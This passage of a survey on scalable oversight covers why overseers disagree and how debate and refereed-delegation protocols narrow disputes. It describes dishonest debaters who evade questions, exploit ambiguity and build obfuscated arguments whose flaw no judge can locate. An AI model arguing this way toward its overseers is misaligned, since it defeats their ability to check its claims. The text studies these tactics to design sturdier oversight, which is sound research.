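| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that doctors can agree that a question has no settled answer, and also agree on whether the chatbot's reply reflects this. So overseers won't necessarily disagree about a hard subject, and an organisation should check whether they have the facts they need before it breaks their question down.

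The three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, and the other explanations that Borgohain and Mariathas tried did no better. Removing the votes of the seven doctors with the most unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. When they tried to predict which cases would divide the doctors, simple features such as the length of the reply gave an AUROC of 0.58, and a numerical representation of the full text gave 0.485, which is no better than guessing. If the text of a case barely predicts whether people will disagree, it is unlikely to show why, so finding the cause probably requires the overseers' reasons.

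Borgohain and Mariathas also report that the individual doctor accounts for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the case for the remaining 81.8%. The last figure covers more than disagreement. Their statistical model has no separate term for the quality of the reply, so the 81.8% includes differences in whether replies meet a criterion. It also includes chance, because some doctors might have answered differently on another day, and the model can't separate this out when no doctor judged the same case twice.

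Missing information is hard to distinguish from ambiguity when researchers decide how much people see. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) attributes about a third of the differing labels from its crowd workers to "inherent ambiguity". The workers labelled how two pieces of text were related, for example as cause and effect, but saw only one or two sentences on either side. In one example from a novel, they could not tell how the characters were related, and they might have agreed on a label if they had read the whole chapter.

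### Ambiguous questions and different values

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the answer if the question is ambiguous. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a single "pass" or "fail" in a safety test hides several judgements, including whether the model completed the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to refuse. A model that refuses a harmless request may have followed the policy but failed the user, so one evaluator could pass it and another could fail it even though they agree on what it did. Reynolds therefore has evaluators record these judgements separately and treats disagreement as a possible sign that the test item or the instructions are faulty.

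Decomposition clearly suits this case, because each sub-question has one meaning and the evaluators may well agree on all of them. Someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. Reynolds tried the scheme on only 18 test items, which was enough to show that it is workable but not that it reduces disagreement.

Overseers can agree even when a question is ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examines a task in which people read one sentence and decide whether a second one follows from it. In one example, 82 out of 100 people took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although technology can advance in other fields. A panel of three would often be unanimous on that question, and its ambiguity would then never reach the diagnosis step.

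On other sentence pairs, people divide into stable camps. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of about 500 pairs, using a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. If disagreement were noise around one correct answer, the ratings for each pair should form a single hump. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single hump and another that could have several, then tested both on ten held-back ratings. The two models did equally well for most pairs. Where they differed, the model with several humps nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better, so the camps were not an accident of whose ratings were used to fit the models.

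The disagreements also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context. When judges remain split like this, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each view, but the ratings still don't show why they differ. A more precise question could resolve the disagreement if the judges read a word differently, but not if they want different things.

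In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found many disagreements of the second kind in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent, they found that people disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disputes and sorted the causes into ten categories. A dispute can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

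| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
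| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Overseers sometimes disagree because a request is unclear. For instance, when someone asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one reply described the server in the first person and the other produced a command prompt. Both are sensible readings of the request. Disputes about length arise even when everyone understands the question, because some people prefer shorter answers. A sub-question could establish whether the shorter reply leaves out anything important, but not how much detail a reader should want.

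These figures come from people who were asked which reply they preferred. Taste would matter less on a panel checking a proof, so errors would presumably cause a larger share of its disputes. Sorting the disputes also takes judgement. Three of the researchers independently classified the same 100 disputes, and their agreement was moderate (alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

When overseers disagree because their values differ, it may be best to record the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, which learn from human verdicts to score a chatbot's replies, favoured one reply in a pair about as strongly when people disagreed over the pair as when they agreed. They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply, and these were much better at recognising which pairs would divide people, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. An organisation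 that needs a single answer can instead have the person responsible set a policy, such as refusing a request whenever any reviewer considers it unsafe.

### Which disputes discussion resolves

Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disagreements people can resolve through discussion. They put crowd workers into groups of three with one dissenter, though some groups fell to two when a member dropped out. The groups discussed either whether an Amazon review was sarcastic or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Afterwards, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable", and selected reasons for the disagreement from a list. A case counted as resolved if everyone's final label was the same.

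Groups were less likely to resolve a case when workers attributed their disagreement to subjectivity, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. The odds of resolving a case were about one-ninth as high when everyone in the group called it subjective as when nobody did. For each of the other two reasons, the odds were a little under a quarter as high. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be quick to call a question subjective.

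Groups also sometimes agreed on the wrong label. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to have settled on the correct label. This may be specific to the task, because the rules told workers not to guess at facts the sentence left out, so a group could settle the matter by citing the rule. Groups that thought the case needed more expertise were more likely to have settled on the wrong label. Both estimates are imprecise, but the second supports bringing in an expert when overseers say they lack the expertise, since discussion could otherwise lead them to agree on a wrong answer and hide the disagreement.

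When two workers disagreed with a third, the group adopted the pair's label about half the time, so the workers did not simply give in to the majority.

### Diagnosis before treatment

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, built and tested a system for group judgements that is the closest working model of the loop's diagnosis step. It measures two kinds of uncertainty and applies a different remedy to each. Neither remedy is decomposition, but the system shows how an organisation might decide how to handle a disputed question.

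It begins by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one. Someone who finds an item confusing will mark a wide range, and two people with firm but opposite views will mark narrow ranges far apart. The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score measures how much less the ranges overlap than they would if someone had placed them at random. For two raters i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, it is the average, taken from each rater's side, of

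width of j's range − (length of overlap / width of i's range).

Suppose two reviewers rate the risk of a code change. One accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The ambiguity score is 0.6. The ranges overlap by 0.5, which is 83% of each, whereas random placement would give about 60%. The disagreement score is therefore −0.23, and a negative score means more agreement than chance. These reviewers are unsure but not in conflict. If one had accepted 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9, ambiguity would fall to 0.2 and disagreement would rise to 0.2.

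The formula understates disagreement between very confident people. If the second pair of reviewers narrowed their ranges to 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9, the disagreement score would fall to 0.1, even though they would be further apart than before. An organisation using ranges to choose which disputes to break down should correct for this, because it wants to find clashes between confident overseers.

The remaining steps depend on the two scores:

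1. If ambiguity is above a threshold, someone adds context to the item.
2. If disagreement is above a threshold, a new group rates the item, discusses it, and writes a general guideline that would prevent similar disputes.
3. The organisation adds the context to the item and the guideline to everyone's instructions, then collects new ratings, repeating the process if necessary.

Chen and Zhang tested the remedies on 50 pairs of words, which crowd workers rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which they rated for toxicity. Separate groups of workers rated every item with no help, with context, or with the new guidelines. The context was an example sentence for each word or, for a Wikipedia comment, the comment it replied to.

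| Change compared with no help | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.1% | +3.5% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, with about five ratings each. Some of the improvement is also likely to be chance, because the items with the most extreme scores tend to score less extremely when other people rate them. This effect cannot easily explain the whole result, since the remedy meant for the other kind of uncertainty did not produce a statistically significant fall on the same items.

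Giving every item the same treatment worked less well. Context reduced ambiguity overall, but disagreement rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A worker who learns what a comment was replying to may become surer of a view that others don't share. Guidelines had no significant effect across all the items, and ambiguity and disagreement both rose slightly. One guideline was to count opposites such as light and dark as similar, which helps with those pairs but may only give people more to think about when they judge other pairs. Guidelines made ratings of the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous.

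Chen and Zhang simulated targeted treatment using the ratings they already had. They used the ratings with context for the most ambiguous tenth of items, the ratings with guidelines for the most disputed tenth, and the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity and average disagreement both fell in both tasks. The largest falls were 8.7% in disagreement about words and 6.4% in ambiguity about comments. Neither fall was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because at least 80% of the ratings stayed the same. The simulation suggests but does not prove that matching the remedy to the cause avoids the side effects of uniform treatment.

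The study also measured only uncertainty, not accuracy, because these tasks have no agreed correct answers. A guideline that led everyone to make the same mistake would have counted as a success.

### Strict and lenient AI judges

AI judges often disagree because one is stricter than the other. *Judging the Judges* trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions and had two AI judges score each of its answers from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. In one case, the criteria required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the answer argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99, and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In another case, the answer correctly named the hormone motilin but omitted a second required term, and the scores were 4.00 and 2.63.

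The criteria in both cases were explicit, so rewording them would probably not have helped. These two judges' scores were far enough apart to count as a strong disagreement on about a quarter of 25,600 answers from four training runs, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of those disagreements. When one judge is reliably more lenient, an organisation can adjust that judge's scores or give both judges examples of how much each fault should lower the score.

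Decomposition might settle part of such a dispute. Each judge had read the whole list of criteria and given a single score. If asked separately, "Does the answer name the second term?", two competent judges should agree. They could still disagree about how many points to deduct for the omission, which is a question of policy. The researchers did not test decomposition and instead removed the disputed answers from training.

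A model trained on the average of two judges' scores reached 0.307 on HealthBench. Removing the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised this to 0.347, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The top result, 0.364, came from a version with a different pair of judges that also gave more weight to the more confident one. On GPQA, the science test, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

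Removing too many lowered the model's score. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, it scored 0.314 with nothing removed, 0.273 with 2% removed, 0.330 with 5% removed and 0.251 with 14% removed, which was worse than before training. There is no obvious reason why removing only 2% should hurt, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of these results.

The researchers warn that this method could discard cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses. In their runs where GPT-4o-mini was nearly always the lenient judge, the DeepSeek model had objected to almost all the discarded answers. Losing those objections may be acceptable for training, but a company deciding whether to release a payment system should read them.

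### Ignorant judges and divided experts

An AI judge can also be uncertain for two different reasons. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to separate them. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would vote on an item. If it predicts an even split, the experts may be divided, in which case asking more of them won't change anything. Or the judge may not know what they think, and then a few expert votes would be valuable.

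Lail's method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of votes, and adds any real votes to them. Suppose the prediction is worth five votes and the judge expects an even split on two questions. Nobody has voted on the first, while ten experts have voted on the second and split five to five. The combined estimate is 50–50 both times, so the entropy is 1 bit for each and a trigger based on entropy would treat the questions alike. But the first estimate rests on the equivalent of five votes and the second on fifteen. Lail splits the entropy into two parts:

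total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance about the experts.

Ignorance is about 0.13 bits for the first question and 0.05 bits for the second, so the next expert should spend their time on the first.

Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known probabilities. A language model read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of the model's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual errors and was almost unrelated to how unpredictable the die was. The model's stated confidence was useless for estimating ignorance, since it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when the description gave enough to predict almost perfectly.

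The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could be sent for more labels, choosing them by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, a much simpler rule, sending the pairs with the fewest labels so far, did about as well. The judge's predictions seemed about equally trustworthy on every pair, so the number of labels was almost the only thing that distinguished one pair from another. Choosing by ignorance needs a test on material that the judge knows better in some parts than in others before anyone can say whether it is worth the extra effort.

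Lail calls disagreement among experts irreducible, but only in the sense that more votes won't reduce it. A test could settle the dispute about double charges, for example, though more engineers might not have. A method that separates ignorance from disagreement is therefore useful for deciding when to ask for more opinions, but someone still has to look at what the experts disagree about to decide when to break a question down.

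### Errors in a long chain of reasoning

Decomposition helps most when overseers have the same facts, interpret the question the same way and want the same outcome, but must reason through many steps to reach a verdict. Suppose a reviewer follows a charge through 30 steps of the new code and gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. Careful reviewers will therefore often disagree, even though each was reasonable at every step.

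Asking another reviewer for an overall opinion is a poor way to settle the disagreement, because that reviewer also has a 45% chance of making a mistake somewhere. A reviewer asked about a single step has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. The company can save most of the work by asking only about the steps on which the reviewers differ, provided they wrote their steps down and reasoned in roughly the same way. If one reviewer reasoned from the code and the other from past outages, they may have no steps in common to compare.

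## Following a dispute down to one checkable claim

Two reviewers who have each traced a charge through 30 steps can compare their notes line by line to find where they first disagree. That is too slow for a program that runs for a billion steps, or for an argument too long for anyone to read. Computer scientists have designed faster methods in which the disagreement determines what to check next, and the judge may need to check only one small claim.

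In these methods, the disagreement is between the two parties that produced the work, either computers that ran the same program or AI systems that argue for different answers. A single judge decides between them. A panel's trigger instead fires when the judges disagree, so a panel cannot use these methods without changes.

### Halving a disputed computation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a method for a client whose computer is too weak to run a large program. The client pays several servers to run it and doesn't trust any of them, but is certain to get the right answer as long as at least one is honest. The paper calls this refereed delegation, and the journal version is titled *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

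If the servers all return the same result, the client accepts it. If two results differ, the client acts as referee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains why the referee doesn't have to rerun the program. Both servers began in the same state (the contents of the machine's memory) and ended in different ones, so there must be a step that they entered in the same state and left in different states.

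Suppose the program has 1,024 steps and the servers first disagree at step 700. The referee asks both for their state at the midpoint of the disputed range. If the states match, the first disagreement is in the later half, and if they differ, it is in the earlier half.

| Round | Compare the states after step | Result | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 513–768 |
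| 3 | 640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

The referee then takes the state that both servers reported after step 699, runs step 700, and sees whose result is wrong. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a billion steps take 30 rounds. Each time, the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint of their memory, instead of the whole memory. The hash also stops them from claiming a different state later, because they could not produce one with the same hash.

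The guarantee depends on at least one server being honest. An honest server's states are all correct, so any state the other server agrees with is also correct. The referee therefore needs to check only the point where they differ. If both servers are dishonest, the referee exposes one of them but accepts the other's wrong result. If they return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to investigate.

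The steps also have to be well defined, so that two honest servers always get the same result. Arun and colleagues adapted the method to training and running AI models, where this isn't true by default. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two honest servers could therefore get different results without either making a mistake. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, but with it, training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one chip and 374% longer on another with less memory.

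The search can also split the disputed range into more than two parts at a time, as their version does. Comparing hashes takes little computation, so the servers send a batch of them at once and the referee looks for the first mismatch. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each server repeats less than 6% of the training to find the disputed training step. The search then continues inside that step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee can check that operation with about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

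Few oversight questions are as clear-cut as "did this server run the program correctly?" *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how a weak judge can use two competing systems to assess a trained model, and notes that the known refereed delegation protocols don't seem to apply directly. A question such as how accurate a model is on average has no list of steps that both sides have carried out.

### Debate as a search

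Debate extends the search to questions where the judge has no program to rerun. One system, the defender, breaks its answer into parts, and another, the challenger, picks the part to attack.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below some very large number. The defender states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the challenger picks a wrong one. The defender splits that half in turn, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

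Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In another example from the same paper, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before. If the first system had switched to recommending Hawaii, it would have lost for abandoning its own answer.

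In theory, this lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any question in the class PSPACE, provided both systems play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps. But perfect play is a strong assumption, because the challenger must always know which part is wrong. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this is true.

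The challenger's job is to object, so a dispute is no evidence that the answer is wrong. Judging the answer requires finding the claim the dispute comes down to and checking who is right about it. Panel members have no duty to disagree, so a split verdict among them, unlike a debater's objection, can trigger breaking the question down.

### Trials with human debaters

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. A typical problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

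Free-text debates fell short of narrowing a dispute to one checkable claim, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debaters were good at evasion. One of them, when asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would still leave the water level unchanged, replied by asking what "density varying" meant and posing a new question on another point. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to break the problem down. They could then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within a misleading framework. People who write sub-questions face the same risk, since a poor split can mislead even when every sub-answer is correct.

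The researchers responded with stricter rules:

1. Each round is about one claim and an objection to it. The debaters write at the same time, and each supports their side with two to four smaller claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument, or to the way the parts fit together.
3. For each objection, the other debater either concedes it, and it becomes part of their argument, or challenges it.
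4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The rules limited each argument to 250 characters, and the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, so that the test would be hard.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a toy question. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects to the supporting claim that five of them are no greater than 10, and says that only four are. The dishonest debater challenges this, so the next round is only about the numbers up to 10. In that round, the dispute narrows to whether one or two primes lie between 5 and 10. The judge can see that 7 is the only one, and doesn't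 have to count the rest.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so any claim that both accept counts as true, and a debater whom the judge catches lying loses. Like the honest server in refereed delegation, this assumption confines the checking to what is in dispute. Barnes and colleagues argue that the rule encourages honesty even if the assumption is sometimes false, because a debater facing such a judge does best by telling the truth. They also warn that when AI systems are trained this way, a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give a dishonest system no credit for becoming slightly less dishonest, so the system may never learn to be honest.

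### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The new rules made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could claim to have meant the sense of "the iceberg" that made that step true.

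Asking for definitions would solve this, but the judge did not have time for every definition. The judge also could not rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because the debaters had only a few hundred characters and even the honest one was bound to write some ambiguous sentences.

Cross-examination solved this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the earlier statement. That copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adapt its answer. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

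Researchers can't copy a person the way an AI company can save a copy of a model, so they considered two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the point where the term in question first appeared and replay the debate from there. In the other, each debater has a teammate who sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers for them, which gives the debaters a reason to write down clearly what they mean. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no measurements of how much.

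A later rule covers arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together. Each round now also includes the question of whether these claims, taken as given, really favour the answer. The honest debater can pursue that question instead of having to find fault with a true claim.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The rules still relied on the honest debater to know which part of a bad argument was wrong. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often keep the honest one from knowing this by using what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that such an argument has a fatal error, but neither knows where it is.

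Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but finding them is vastly harder. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of those two claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, so the honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again.

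A challenger who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the one faulty step among 1,024 after ten rounds of halving. The referee in the earlier example found it every time because both servers had carried out and recorded every step, and comparing their records showed where they differed. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is wrong for a reason unrelated to the opponent's argument, and then has no correct version of that argument to compare it with.

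This happened to Barnes when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that the distances were equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the opposing argument used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to conclude that the distances were different, and she could not find the mistake in it.

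Such arguments are easy to make. A debater defending a false conclusion F can choose a statement A that could equally well be true or false, then claim that A is true and that F follows from A. Because F is false, the first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack, and the debater can defend each claim by the same method. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics problem they were studying.

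A judge can't protect against this by rejecting long arguments in which nobody finds a mistake, because many honest arguments are also long and depend on every step. The researchers wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw, so the argument must either be small enough for this to work or stay correct unless many of its parts are wrong.

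### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the challenger, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover splits that sub-claim next, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one directly. The prover gains points if the probability was wrong in the direction it named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

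Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. In a simplified version of the scoring, if the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains nothing, and the same is true if it says that 90% is too high. The estimator can still be certain that the whole argument fails, because one of the ten sub-claims is false.

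An honest prover has a harder time. Suppose the argument needs all ten sub-claims and all ten are true. A dishonest estimator could give each the same 90% and insist that the argument fails, while being only ten percentage points off on each. To rule this out, the honest prover has to find an argument that small doubts cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10. If a claim needs support from a majority of many studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is about 4.

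If the argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still can't gain by lying, on average, but an honest prover may also lose. The method therefore rejects some true claims in order to reject false ones that look the same. In code review, the author of a change would have to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even if the reviewer doubts any one of them.

The two systems also need similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could find flaws that the estimator cannot. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't cover each one. The estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the definition given here comes from the corrected version of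 July 2026.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open how often people will be able to find stable arguments for true conclusions. In a reply, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She saw the difficulty as accepting the honest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. She also suggested that her honest debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

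### Choosing what to check at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The defender splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the sub-claims, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the sub-claims support the conclusion. The defender then splits that sub-claim, and after d levels a person judges the one remaining claim.

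Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong sub-answers. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Each sub-claim i gets a weight t<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight. It is small when many sub-answers have to be wrong together to change the conclusion, and large when one or two are enough.

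Suppose the defender claims that most of nine studies support a claim, and marks six as supporting it. At least two of those six must be wrong for the majority to be lost, so the smallest sensitive blocks are pairs taken from the six. Giving each of the six a weight of ½ makes every pair total 1. No smaller overall weight gives every pair at least 1, so ρ = 6 × ½ = 3. The challenger picks one of the six, each with probability 1/6. If the claim is false, the challenger therefore has at least a 1/3 chance of picking a wrong one.

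The general proof follows the same reasoning:

1. If the defender's conclusion is wrong, correcting all the wrong sub-answers would change it, so those sub-answers form a sensitive block.
2. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, the limit that the protocol sets.
3. The challenger picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, and so picks a wrong one with a probability of at least 1/ρ.
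4. The defender now has to defend a wrong answer to the sub-claim, so the same reasoning applies at the next level.

After d levels, the probability of reaching a wrong claim that the person can judge is at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>. The challenger only needs to know how the argument fits together, not where the flaw is.

The following table applies this to arguments with three levels, where each level splits every claim into nine. There are 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 claims at the bottom, and a person judges one of them in each run. The last column gives the number of runs that guarantee a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion.

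| How the sub-claims support the conclusion | ρ | Chance of catching an error per run | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, eight of nine marked true | 2 | at least 1 in 8 | 23 |
| Majority needed, six of nine marked true | 3 | at least 1 in 27 | 80 |
| Majority needed, five of nine marked true | 5 | at least 1 in 125 | 373 |
| All nine needed | 9 | at least 1 in 729 | 2,183 |

When an argument has more evidence than it needs, a person can check it by judging a small fraction of its claims. Random checks are worse than going through all 729 claims in order if every claim is essential. The protocol handles obfuscated arguments by limiting ρ, which excludes the fragile ones. The argument about the factors of RSA-2048 needs every range to be free of factors, so splitting the number line into more ranges only raises its ρ. The limit also excludes long honest proofs that depend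 on every step.

Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for judgements without using any knowledge of how people reach them. Such a protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ<sup>d</sup> to catch errors reliably. Their protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in other respects, because its guarantee holds for each question and its challenger follows a fixed procedure. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best probabilities depend on the prover's strategy.

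In the mathematics, the person's judgement of the last claim is correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and these add up over repeated runs. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, an honest defender who faces 80 runs will lose at least one of them about 80% of the time. A panel of several people could recheck each rejected claim. If their mistakes are independent, they will remove nearly all the wrong rejections, with little extra work because rejections are rare.

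### Using these methods when the judges disagree

The closest match is two overseers who have traced the same process, like the reviewers with their 30 steps. If they write down their intermediate results, five rounds of halving will find a step where their results diverge, and a third person or a test can settle it. But unlike an honest server, both reviewers can get steps wrong. If each gets a step right 98% of the time, independently of the other, both will make at least one mistake about one time in five. Settling one step shows who was wrong there, but it isn't enough reason to accept the other reviewer's final verdict. The reviewer who was wrong should redo the later steps from the corrected point, and the two should then compare results again, repeating this until they agree.

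When the overseers share no steps, as when one reviewer of the payment service judges from the code and another from past outages, the rules from the OpenAI trials are more useful. Each reviewer can list the claims behind their verdict, and the other can accept or dispute each one. Only the disputed claims become sub-questions. Reviewers who sincerely disagree have less reason to be evasive than a debater who has to defend a wrong answer, but they can be just as ambiguous. The company can apply the idea behind cross-examination by asking each reviewer what "safe" means before they see the others' reasons, since afterwards they may shift towards a meaning that suits their verdict.

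Accepting undisputed claims is riskier with a panel of reviewers than in a debate. A debate's challenger has an incentive to look for mistakes in everything the defender claims, while a reviewer may let a claim pass because it seemed plausible or had no bearing on their own reasons. An organisation that wants the same protection as debate therefore has to ask someone to attack the claims on which the panel agrees, in addition to resolving the panel's disagreement.

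Panels can also face something like an obfuscated argument, as when an experienced engineer is sure that a change is dangerous but can't find the bug. Suppose the change touches 40 files and is safe only if none has a serious bug. If the engineer can name a suspicious file, the company has one sub-question to answer. If not, and only one file has a bug, checking a file at random finds it one time in 40, so the disagreement hasn't narrowed the search. It would then be better to check every file, or to ask the change's author for evidence that doesn't depend on each file being perfect, such as a trial on a small share of real payments with automatic refunds for any double charge.

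## Experiments with judges on questions where experts disagree

The experiments closest to the loop give a weak judge a question that two stronger advisers have answered differently. The disagreement is between advisers instead of panel members, and it leads to more argument instead of sub-questions. The experiments still show whether judges answer contested questions correctly more often when they see the dispute in finer detail.

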